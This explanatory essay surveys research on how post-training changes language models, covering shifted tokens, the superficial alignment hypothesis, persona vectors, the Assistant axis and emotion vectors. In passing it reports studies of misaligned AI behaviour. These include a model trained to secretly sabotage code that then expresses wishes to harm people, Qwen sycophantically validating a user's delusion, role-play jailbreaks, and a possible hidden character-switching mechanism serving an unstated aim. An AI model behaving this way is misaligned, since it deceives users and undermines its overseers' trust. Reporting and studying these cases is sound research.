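Most of the shifted tokens were of a few kinds. Some open a reply politely, such as "Hello", "Thank" and the "Great" of "Great question" (which may be partly due to ratings that reward agreement). Others organise the text, such as "However", "Instead" and the "Here" that introduces a list. Others appear in refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "cannot" and the first token of "Remember", which often begins a closing reminder. Words that carried facts hardly shifted. In one example, the answer "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were nearly all at unshifted positions. The base model could produce the answer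 fluently once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

The two models' predictions also grew more alike as an answer went on. By the end, the base model's probability for the chosen token could be close to 1. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes the same trend and attributes it to the longer context, which makes sense because after a few sentences the text is plainly an assistant's reply.

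### Why a small share can matter a lot

The figure of about one word in thirteen understates how much post-training changes. At every position in this test, the base model receives the post-trained model's words up to that point, so any different choice it makes is replaced before it predicts the next word. When the base model writes alone, it often repeats the question or makes up further questions.

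A single shifted token can also determine what the next thirty are about. If a reply says that some people would wait and the next token is "However", almost any model will go on to give a reason for not waiting. Every word in that sentence after the first may then count as unshifted, even though the reply would have been one-sided without "However".

Ranks can also miss changes in hedging. In the earlier example with "will" and "may", an added vector raised the probability of "may" from 27% to 73%. If post-training had the same effect, the position would count as only marginal, because "may" was already the base model's second choice. If "may" had gone from 51% to 95%, the position would count as unshifted. A model could therefore become much more cautious with hardly any change in its share of shifted tokens.

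### A base model with three examples

If the base model already has what it needs, a good prompt should bring out much of an assistant's manner without further training. Lin and colleagues tested this by putting general instructions and three sample exchanges, 671 words in all, before each question. In one exchange, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant sympathises, declines to help and suggests talking to someone trusted. The other two are about police interviews and renewable energy.

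GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated their safety. The table gives the averages over all six qualities.

| Base model | Base model with a plain template | Base model with three styled examples | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
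| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples seems to have mattered. With sample answers written in a basic style, the smaller Llama scored 3.18 overall and 3.23 for engagement. With styled answers, it scored 4.65 for engagement, though that prompt also included the general instructions, which may account for some of the difference. Post-training also did some harm. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the prompted Mistral base model correctly gave the new name, while Mistral's post-trained version answered that the name had not changed.

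Lin and colleagues modelled their sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, then used the same two models as raters, so the ratings may be biased towards that style. Human judges did agree with the automatic comparisons 87.8% of the time. The models tested date from 2023, and developers have since put far more work into post-training. The results show that a base model can be made to write like an assistant with little effort, but they aren't a reliable guide to how much today's post-training adds.

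### Is post-training superficial?

These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after finding that about 1,000 example conversations were enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a model learns to write nuanced, considerate prose from the pretraining text, and post-training teaches it to choose that prose over the other kinds it could write.

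*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces the vague "mainly" with a number. The paper defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance. If a short program is enough when the pretrained model is available, then the model already contained most of what the task requires. For mathematics, translation and following instructions, programs of a few kilobytes, about the size of Lin's prompt, were sometimes enough to reach strong performance. But a base model often needed megabytes or gigabytes, whereas after post-training less than one kilobyte was enough.

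According to the paper, pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. This is a useful description, but it stretches the word "superficial", because a gigabyte can hold far more information than a style guide contains.

Researchers have also compared activations in the base and post-trained versions of a model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did so in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, mainly for Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model. They computed a direction for truth from true and false statements, and it was very similar before and after post-training. On statements about cities and their countries, a probe built on the base model sorted the post-trained Llama's activations into true and false with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the post-trained model's own probe.

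Refusal was different. The post-trained Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Ablating its own refusal direction lowered this to 1%, but ablating the base model's refusal direction only lowered it to 95%. Post-training had evidently built a largely different mechanism. Du and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it began with words like "I can't" or "I am sorry", which are the kind of words Lin and colleagues had classed as stylistic. A change in small, polite words can therefore reflect a substantial change inside the model.

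Du and colleagues left open why post-trained models differ from base models in confidence. The two models had nearly the same set of "entropy neurons", which raise or lower a model's confidence in its next token without changing the order of the candidates, so these neurons can't explain the difference.

Researchers can easily overestimate how many new features post-training creates. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once. A crosscoder learns two directions for each feature, one for the base model and one for the chat model. If the base model's direction has zero length, the feature looks like something that post-training added. But the usual training method penalises the length of the directions, which can push the base model's direction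 to zero even when that model weakly represents the concept. The method can also describe the same concept with different features in the two models. The paper found that these problems produced many of the features that had seemed new.

With a better training method, Minder and colleagues still found features specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They represented false information, personal questions and several different grounds for refusing. The first two could well contribute to a nuanced reply, since an assistant has to notice a user's mistaken assumption before it can correct it gently. (Researchers have also found directions for whole character traits.)

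The superficial view is weakest if it means that post-training changes only the last step before the words. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, separated what a model represents from what it does with the information. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were by a person or an AI. Probes could tell the two kinds of text apart well from the activations, but the models' answers could not, and often they had the two the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers worse. (The measure, *d′*, is roughly the number of standard deviations between a model's scores for the two kinds of text, and it fell by 0.34.)

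Post-training had the opposite effect on sentences like "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In every model, a probe could detect almost perfectly whether such sentences were true, but several base models were poor at classifying them as true or false until post-training fixed this.

To locate the changes, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of the other. In the two models he could follow stage by stage, the change in judging authorship was in the early layers, and the repair for negated sentences was in the middle layers. So post-training left much of the information in place but changed how the model used it, starting well before the output. The models were small, with 4 to 12 billion weights. Nobody else can repeat the authorship test because its texts are private, but the negation test uses public data.

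Even for individual words, "stylistic" may be too dismissive a label. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin's ranking to models trained for reasoning and found that many shifted tokens were tied to calculation and tracking constraints. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reported that the probabilities of some discourse markers in two reasoning models differed between attempts that reached right and wrong answers. This is only a correlation, but a "however" or "wait" in such a model may be part of how it gets to the answer.

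*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that giving a base model only the superficial part of what post-training teaches was enough to make its answers safe and inoffensive. A gap remained in school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The same split seems to hold for nuance. The wording of a kind and careful reply was probably available before post-training, but using it at the right moment may depend on changes that a list of shifted words can't show.

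### How human is the result?

An assistant writes less like a person than its base model does, by most of the measures in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers assembled two collections of 12,000 English texts each, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs and transcripts of speech. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the human author's next 500 words. They tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. After they removed texts for which any model had refused or given an unusable answer, 8,290 remained in the main collection.

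The researchers measured 66 features of each passage, using a set that the linguist Douglas Biber had devised to describe how kinds of writing differ. The features range from average word length to grammatical constructions and hedging phrases such as "something like". GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as the human authors. It used 2.1 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". The post-trained Llama models also tended towards dense prose full of nouns, while the base models' rates were similar to the human ones. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

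Vocabulary showed the same split. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues point out that people use such words, but not in news reports and academic papers.

Cautious wording varied by model. Both GPT-4o models used more words like "barely" and "nearly" than the human authors, while all four Llama models used fewer. Reinhart and colleagues say their results agree with earlier work in which ChatGPT used fewer expressions of how sure the writer is. The familiar impression that assistants hedge everything may therefore come from particular models or questions.

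A classifier used the 66 features to identify which of seven sources, the six models or a person, had written a passage. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and it mistook only 4.2% of the models' passages for human writing. A simple classifier that added up the features one by one distinguished base models from people with only about 75% accuracy, but one that could use combinations of features did much better. The task was to continue a text, which also suits base models.

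*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) disputes the role of post-training. Across 13 models, phrases like "in conclusion" were about fifty times as frequent as in human text, but post-training had no statistically significant effect on how far a model's style departed from human writing. The paper attributes the departure to the formal, explanatory tasks that people give models, and to a feedback loop in which one heading or list item makes the next more likely. Both causes are plausible, but a non-significant result from only 13 models doesn't show that post-training has no effect. Reinhart and colleagues compared each base Llama model with its own post-trained version on the same texts, which should be a more sensitive test, though it covers only one family of models.

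Models' writing habits also appear when they help people write or imitate their style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with a model's help contained 50% fewer pronouns than essays people wrote alone, mostly because arguments from personal experience disappeared. Pronouns still fell by 31 to 56% when the model was supposed to make only minimal edits. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested six models on imitating reviews by particular people. On a map of writing styles, each model's imitations still formed a separate cluster.

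"Human-like" can therefore describe either a single reply or a model's replies as a whole. The reply about the lump is human-like in the first sense, because a considerate person could have written it. But if a model wrote to ten thousand people, it would probably use the same constructions and favourite words far more often than ten thousand considerate people would. A reader who sees only one reply cannot notice this repetition. It still affects how well the reply suits that reader, because writing for someone partly means dropping habits that don't suit them.

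### The objection that it is all imitation

A sceptic can accept every result so far and still think they describe a very good mimic. Emily Bender and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that a language model learns which forms of words tend to go together, but that its training gives it no access to what the words are about, and that it has nothing it wants to communicate. They thought its text seems meaningful because readers can't help looking for a mind behind fluent language.

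The argument is powerful when applied to tact. A friend who writes that a lump "may go down by itself" chooses "may" because she isn't sure, and she mentions the long night because she has imagined it. A model has learned that such phrases follow such messages. Lin's results fit this well, since the words that changed were greetings, apologies and connectives, and three sample replies were enough to produce a caring manner. If a model can adopt a tactful manner this easily, that manner need not come with any care or doubt. The word "may" could then do harm, because the woman would take it as a sign of how likely the lump is to be harmless.

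The comparisons are evidence against a crude form of the objection, that models just stitch together or average what they have read. The three sample exchanges can't have contained the answers to 1,000 varied questions, so the model must have applied their manner to new material. Scientific American argues that it also matters to this debate whether chatbots have distinctive habits rather than simply mirroring their training data, but such habits are weaker evidence than they seem. An average of the pretraining text wouldn't contain "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, but a model could have picked up the habit by imitating the replies that developers and raters preferred. Companies don't publish the details of that training, as Reinhart and colleagues note.

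Truth probes are better evidence, because the statements in a pair look almost identical and differ in a single fact. A model that tracked only the look of a sentence could not tell the true statements from the false ones. But a model might do so by recording which cities appear near which countries in its training text and reversing the result after "not". Bender and colleagues could fairly call that knowledge about text, not about the cities. In the authorship test, simple counts of words and short phrases also separated the texts well, so that test required nothing deeper than surface form.

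These comparisons don't show whether a hedge depends on anything like doubt. Lin's ranking can show that post-training made "may" more likely, but it would look the same if the model wrote "may" after every medical question regardless of how likely it was to be wrong. A calibration test on questions of one type would be better evidence. Passing it wouldn't settle whether the model means what it writes, since that depends on what meaning requires. But it would answer the practical part of the objection, because a "may" that reliably goes with a greater chance of error is useful to the woman with the lump.

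## A steady manner: directions for character traits

Millions of people wrote the pretraining text, and a base model can continue in the manner of almost any of them. After the message about the lump, it might write a nurse's answer or a stranger's joke. Because the model picks one token at a time, a reply could begin like the nurse and end like the stranger. But an assistant's reply keeps much the same manner for hundreds of tokens, and researchers have found directions in the activations that help explain why.

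### Staying in character

Some of the steadiness comes from the text itself. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chat system as playing a role. The model continues the conversation as the character in it probably would, and each new sentence is evidence about who that character is. Once a reply has opened with "That sounds like a long night", a sneering second sentence is improbable, because few writers change tone that abruptly.

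Shanahan and colleagues compare this to the game of twenty questions. When a user asks a model to think of an object and then tries to guess it, the model only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones, and need not have settled on an object. If the user regenerates the reply that reveals the object, the model sometimes names a different one that fits equally well. They suggest that a range of characters likewise fits the conversation so far, and that this range shrinks as the conversation goes on, without the model committing to one character. They had base models mainly in mind, and they took no position on whether the network represents these characters internally.

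Later work found features that do seem to maintain a manner. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 3 4B, a small post-trained model, while it answered as the Assistant, played one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story. One feature was active on 1 to 3% of tokens, mostly at the last token before a role-play or story began. Another stayed active over whole stretches of a character's speech, on 21 to 43% of tokens. When the researchers suppressed both, the text read like an assistant trying to play a character. A manner can therefore have one signal that starts it and another that the model keeps recomputing as it writes.

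### A direction for a trait

To find the direction for a chosen trait, many researchers now use the method of *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). *Persona Matters* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Write five instructions that tell the model to show the trait and five that tell it to show the opposite.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under each instruction.
3. Have a second model score the answers from 0 to 100, both for showing the requested manner and for coherence, and keep only those that score at least 50 on both.
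4. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for the two sides.
5. Subtract the second average from the first, as with the direction for "cat" earlier. The difference is the persona vector.

Averaging over whole answers removes most of what changes from word to word. Because both sets of answers respond to the same questions, the subject matter largely cancels out too. The remainder is mostly the difference that persists throughout the answers, which is called "manner" here.

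Suppose the activations had only three numbers, and averaged (4, 1, 2) in warm answers and (1, 1, 3) in cold ones. The direction for warmth would be the difference, (3, 0, −1). To monitor a new reply, a researcher multiplies its average activations by these numbers and adds up the products. A reply averaging (3, 5, 1) scores 9 + 0 − 1 = 8, and one averaging (1, 5, 3) scores 0. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in warm and cold answers. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of (3, 0, −1) to the residual stream at every token.

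Chen and colleagues found directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these directions produced the behaviour. According to a summary in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), instructions, examples in the conversation and further training could all strengthen or weaken the same directions. Researchers can therefore use them to detect unintended changes of character. A sparse autoencoder split the direction for evil into more specific features, including ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

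If these directions come from pretraining, they should be present before any post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 17 intermediate versions of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion weights. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue the description. The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The direction for evil soon reached full strength, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end.

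Directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. After post-training on example conversations, the model was harder to steer towards rudeness. It became harder to steer towards evil and sycophancy only after a further stage, which trained it to prefer some replies to others. The results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

Steering worked, but unevenly. In one comparison, it raised the average score for evil from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100. The standard deviation of the change was 26.5, so a minority of answers probably changed a lot and the rest hardly at all. Successful steering is also weak evidence that a direction has persisted, because the earliest directions still worked even though their cosine similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees.

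Post-training may also make some traits hard to change. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that, on a test with open-ended scenarios, agreeableness and neuroticism were hard to change even with strong instructions. The paper suggests that post-training had already made the models very agreeable and emotionally stable. These traits would help keep a reply to a frightened person calm, but they could also make it hard for the model to tell her something unwelcome.

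### The Assistant among 275 characters

A character combines many traits, and an assistant's manner might depend on the combination. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) therefore compared whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. A separate model checked which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations recorded for those answers.

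They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most, in order of importance. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among characters. The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. It had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at the other.

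When the models answered the same questions as themselves, they were almost at the consultants' end, only 3% of the full range away from it. On the next nine directions, they were between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearer end. So the main difference among the characters is roughly how much each one resembles the Assistant. Lu and colleagues gave this a simpler definition, which they used in most of their experiments:

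Assistant axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations in the other roles

When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main direction ran from traits such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to traits such as "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". A careful, considerate reply needs the traits at the first end. The three models' default characters weren't identical. Gemma's most resembled "calm" and "methodical", Qwen's "pensive" and "meticulous", and Llama's "patient" and "diplomatic".

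Steering confirmed that the axis affects the text. When the researchers gave Qwen the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that it was a language model developed in China. When they steered it away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steered further, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose.

Together, the directions for character accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations over ordinary assistant replies. The rest probably reflects differences in topic and sentence structure.

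### When the manner slips

To see what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with other models playing the user. The activations stayed in the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position moved from the previous reply. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near the Assistant end. Messages in which users disclosed distress, asked for a particular author's voice or pressed the model about its inner life moved it away. The gradual slide in the therapy conversations may therefore come partly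 from users' messages becoming more emotional. In the message about the lump, the user asks a practical question and also discloses distress, so it could pull the model in both directions.

Danilov and colleagues found something similar with the feature that stayed active while a character spoke. It was active in 4.3% of ordinary Assistant replies, but in 23% of replies to users who expressed stress. Some of those replies had stage directions or other theatrical elements. Stressed users may therefore be more likely to receive an odd answer when they most need a measured one.

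Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such slips by activation capping. At each token, the software measures how far the residual stream points along the axis, and if the value is below a set minimum, it adds enough of the axis to reach it:

new stream = stream − axis × min(position − minimum, 0)

If the minimum is 5 and the position is 2, the last term is −3, so the software adds three units of the axis. If the position is 7, the term is 0 and the stream doesn't change. Ordinary steering shifts every token by the same amount, whereas capping doesn't change a reply that is already in the normal range.

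The researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the models on 1,100 prompts that use an assigned role to get harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But they had tried many settings and picked the best using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts might be smaller.

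A less harmful answer isn't necessarily a more nuanced one. The closest evidence on nuance comes from only one conversation, a staged one in which a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but as the user kept objecting, it moved away from the Assistant end of the axis and its hedging disappeared. When the user mentioned worried relatives, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, which prevented that movement, Qwen kept hedging and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

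A change in a model's behaviour can accompany movement along the axis without depending on it. *Social Priors* (2026) applied the published axis and capping settings for Qwen to four versions of a model whose further training had given them different social expectations. All four had moved away from the Assistant end, but capping did not change how often they endorsed the claims specific to their training, and the rate stayed above 96%.

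*ContextEcho* (2026) found that models drifted in long coding sessions, although coding had kept models steady in the earlier study, *The Assistant Axis*. The conversations in that study stopped after 15 turns, which may explain the difference. *ContextEcho* covered 23 models from 10 organisations, and some drifted much more than others. The changes were mostly in register and in how the models presented their identity.

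A character that exists only in the instructions can fade much sooner. In 2024, Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). They attributed such drift to later tokens attending less to the opening instructions. Post-training avoids this weakness by putting the default character into the weights.

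### Did post-training select the Assistant or build it?

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that post-training works mostly by selection. Their account resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, but they say that post-training picks out and refines a whole character, the Assistant, from the many that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. They call this the persona selection model and acknowledge that Shanahan and others had the idea earlier.

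Some of their best evidence comes from surprising side effects of training. Researchers trained a model to give archaic names for birds, and it then also gave the number of US states as 38. Others trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to generate text expressing a wish to harm people. These side effects make sense if the training changed the model's estimate of who is writing. Someone who uses the old bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and someone who secretly sabotages code probably has bad intentions. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, training on the same code did not lead to the broader bad behaviour.

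Internal evidence also suggests that character directions originate in pretraining. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the corresponding base models, which then more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists and consultants. The axis evidently had a meaning before post-training created the Assistant. *Persona Vectors*, *The Assistant Axis* and *The Persona Selection Model* share an author, Jack Lindsey, so they are not fully independent, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues, a separate group, also traced character directions back to pretraining.

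The rival view is that post-training builds something new. The largely new refusal mechanism in Llama, described in the previous section, supports this view, as do the few features that researchers have found only in post-trained models. Marks and colleagues accept that these features show post-training teaches something new. They add that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, current methods would make selection look more complete than it is.

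They also report an experiment of their own that doesn't fit pure selection. A user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task that the Assistant prefers if a coin lands heads and a harmful task if it lands tails. The text breaks off just before the user gives the result. Claude completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore also affected how the model continued the user's words, when it should simply have been predicting a coin toss. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced how the model writes other characters, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

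Marks and colleagues consider several possibilities between these two. In one, post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep the user engaged. Each reply would still sound like one coherent character, but the mechanism would choose the character to serve an aim that none of the characters had. A persona vector would not reveal that aim, because it measures only which character is present.

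Danilov and colleagues' results complicate the idea that the Assistant is just one character among many. When Gemma played the janitor or the dog, many of the Assistant's features stayed active. One of these features, which makes the model validate the user's feelings and comfort the user, was active in at least 99.5% of the replies by the Assistant and by each of the four roles. In stories, the features for the Assistant's traits were active at most 2.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that an assigned role is the Assistant with something added, whereas a story character lacks the Assistant's core.

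The contrast with stories is partly due to the design of the prompts. Users expressed feelings in the role-play prompts but not in the story requests, which gave a feature for comforting the user little to respond to. The overlap between the Assistant and the roles is more convincing. It suggests that post-training selected one character from the stock and also gave some of the Assistant's habits to the other characters that the model plays in conversation.

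Post-training still seems to shape manner mostly by selecting among traits the model already has. The directions for rudeness and sycophancy exist long before post-training and continue to work after it. Post-training adds a strong default manner and some new mechanisms for cases such as refusal.

### Training a character on purpose

AI companies shape this default deliberately. Anthropic has described training Claude towards traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, and OpenAI publishes a list of the behaviour it wants. Because the companies keep their full methods secret, *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public method and tested it on small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3.

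Researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease", for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving one. A larger model answered prompts in each character, and the researchers trained a smaller model to make those answers more likely than its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself, and was trained on those too.

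The aim was to change the model's manner without changing the content of its answers. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama declined in one flat sentence. The loving version gently suggested healthier approaches, and the poetic one compared patient effort to a river carving stone. None of the versions explained where to buy steroids.

Asking a model to describe its own personality is unreliable, so Maiya and colleagues measured its choices. They gave it two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. Another model read the reply and judged which trait it showed. The researchers applied the rating system used for chess players to 25,000 such judgements, ranking the traits by how strongly the model favoured them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before the training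 to 0.87 after it, so models from three companies had moved towards the same character.

The trained characters were also harder to break with prompts designed for that purpose than characters produced by instructions or steering, and the models did about as well as before on standard tests of ability. GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the example answers and judged the traits, which is a weakness because it may recognise its own idea of sarcasm or warmth more easily than a human reader would.

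The rankings also distinguished two kinds of considerate manner. One set of statements aimed at love for all living beings, and the other at the flourishing of humanity, which included telling people hard truths. Both made Llama less arrogant. The first also made it gentler and more contemplative, while the second made it put more weight on ethics and less inclined to flatter. A developer who asks only for kindness may therefore get a model that is gentle with a user but less ready to tell her to see a doctor.

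## Tone: emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A character can stay the same while its tone changes. A reply to the woman with the lump, for example, might begin gently and turn firm when it reaches the two-week limit. Researchers compute directions for character traits by averaging over whole answers, so these directions are a poor guide to changes within an answer. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that change from one phrase to the next. They work at Anthropic and studied one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

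The researchers had reason to expect representations of emotion. An angry customer and a satisfied one phrase the same request differently, so pretraining should favour a model that represents the writer's emotion. The same representations could then shape the Assistant's replies.

### A vector for each of 171 emotions

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. The researchers told Claude not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through behaviour and circumstances. In one of the "loving" stories, a man who has grown fond of his neighbour's dog mends the fence twice and leaves one board loose each time.

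The researchers then computed a vector for each emotion:

1. Run the stories through the model and record the residual stream at every token from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average these activations over all the stories for one emotion.
3. Subtract the average over all the emotions.
4. Record the model's activations on dialogues with no emotional content and find the main directions in which they vary, enough to cover half of the variation. Remove from the vector whatever lies along those directions.

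Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 4) over the "loving" stories and (2, 3) over all the stories. Subtracting gives (3, 1). If unemotional dialogues differ from one another mostly in the second number, that number probably reflects something like topic or layout. The last step removes it, leaving (3, 0). The researchers measure an emotion in new text the same way as with persona vectors, but token by token. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

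Several checks suggest that the vectors represent more than the stories they were derived from. Across a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. When the model was steered with each vector and asked "What just happened?", it replied that it lacked context or information, sometimes in a tone that matched the vector, and didn't describe events from the stories.

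The vectors' direct effects on the logits also make sense. The "sad" vector raises "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The "loving" vector raises "loved" and "treasure", and the tokens it lowers most include "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly". Writers use those words to distance themselves from a claim, so making prose warmer may also make it express slightly less doubt, though later layers could offset this direct effect.

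The vectors differ most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which accounts for 26% of their variation in a principal component analysis. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along this direction correlated with the pleasantness ratings at 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. The next direction, with 15% of the variation, roughly separates calm emotions from intense ones (a correlation of 0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check. They expect a simple analysis of the emotion words alone might find a similar arrangement.

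Another experiment tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. The researchers gave Claude pairs from a list of 64 activities, asked which it would prefer, and turned the answers into scores with the chess rating system. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed an activity's description raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. The highest-scoring activity, at 2,885, was to "openly admit when you are uncertain or might be wrong". "Blissful" was barely active on that description, so the stated preference for admitting doubt probably has another source.

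### The colon before the reply

In the researchers' chat format, the word "Assistant" and a colon come between the user's message and the reply. If the model represents the reply's tone before writing it, the colon is a good place to look, because it is the last token before the reply. It is also the same token in every conversation, so any difference in its residual stream must come from the earlier text, through attention.

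A sad message usually calls for a sympathetic reply, so it is hard to tell whether a vector represents the user's emotion or the emotion of the coming reply. To separate the two, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which they should differ. In one, a user has put a whole retirement fund into a cryptocurrency on a colleague's recommendation. In another, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing to worry about. In a third, a user complains that the last answer was a waste of time.

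Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings at the colon (0.11). "Loving" rose substantially at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user's mood. Other emotions carried over only when they suited the reply, as a user's excitement about a surprising fact did.

The researchers then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over them. The reply about the chest pains began, "I appreciate you sharing this, but I need to be direct". Readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with only 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The colon readings therefore account for 76% of the variation in the reply readings, and those from the user's message account for 35%.

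Part of the model's tone is therefore in place before it writes the first word. But the test used only eight prompts and the opening words of each reply, and it shows only a correlation. The colon also comes right before the reply, where we would expect the closest match. We can't tell much from this result about whether a reply's last sentence has the tone predicted at the colon.

A longer transcript shows the same separation within one exchange. A user writes, with many exclamation marks, about how exciting it is to talk to an AI. The "happy" vector is active on both the message and the reply. The "calm" vector is essentially inactive on the message, but becomes active at the colon just before the reply and stays active through the reply, which is warm but more measured.

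### From words to situations

A considerate tone depends on the situation, and single words can give the wrong idea of it. "The lump has gone" and "The lump has grown" differ by one word but call for different replies. To test whether the vectors could reflect such differences, Sofroniew and colleagues changed one detail of a prompt and compared the layers.

In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The user had taken either 1,000 mg, a safe dose, or 8,000 mg, a life-threatening one. At the digit that changed, early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the gap was greatest at the colon. Since the user was delighted in both versions, the vector's activity must have depended on what the dose meant and not simply on the user's mood.

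Two versions of another prompt described a couple whose ten-year marriage had lately been going either "really good" or "really hard". Both then described the same big anniversary party the next day, with close friends and live music. In early layers, activity differed mainly at the word "good" or "hard". Later layers kept part of the difference throughout the description of the party. At the colon, as the model prepared its reply, the "happy" vector was much more active for the couple who were doing well.

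Negation gave a similar result. When a user said they did *not* feel an emotion, early layers represented the emotion at the word that named it about as strongly as if the user did feel it. By the late layers, the strength of that representation had dropped almost to zero.

The researchers also wrote 16 texts about two people with different emotions, such as one who is nervous and a friend who is calm. When the text later referred to the friend as "her", the emotion vectors showed little activity at that word in early layers, but the vector for the friend's emotion became active again in later layers. The word "her" doesn't convey calmness, so the model must have retrieved that information from the earlier sentence.

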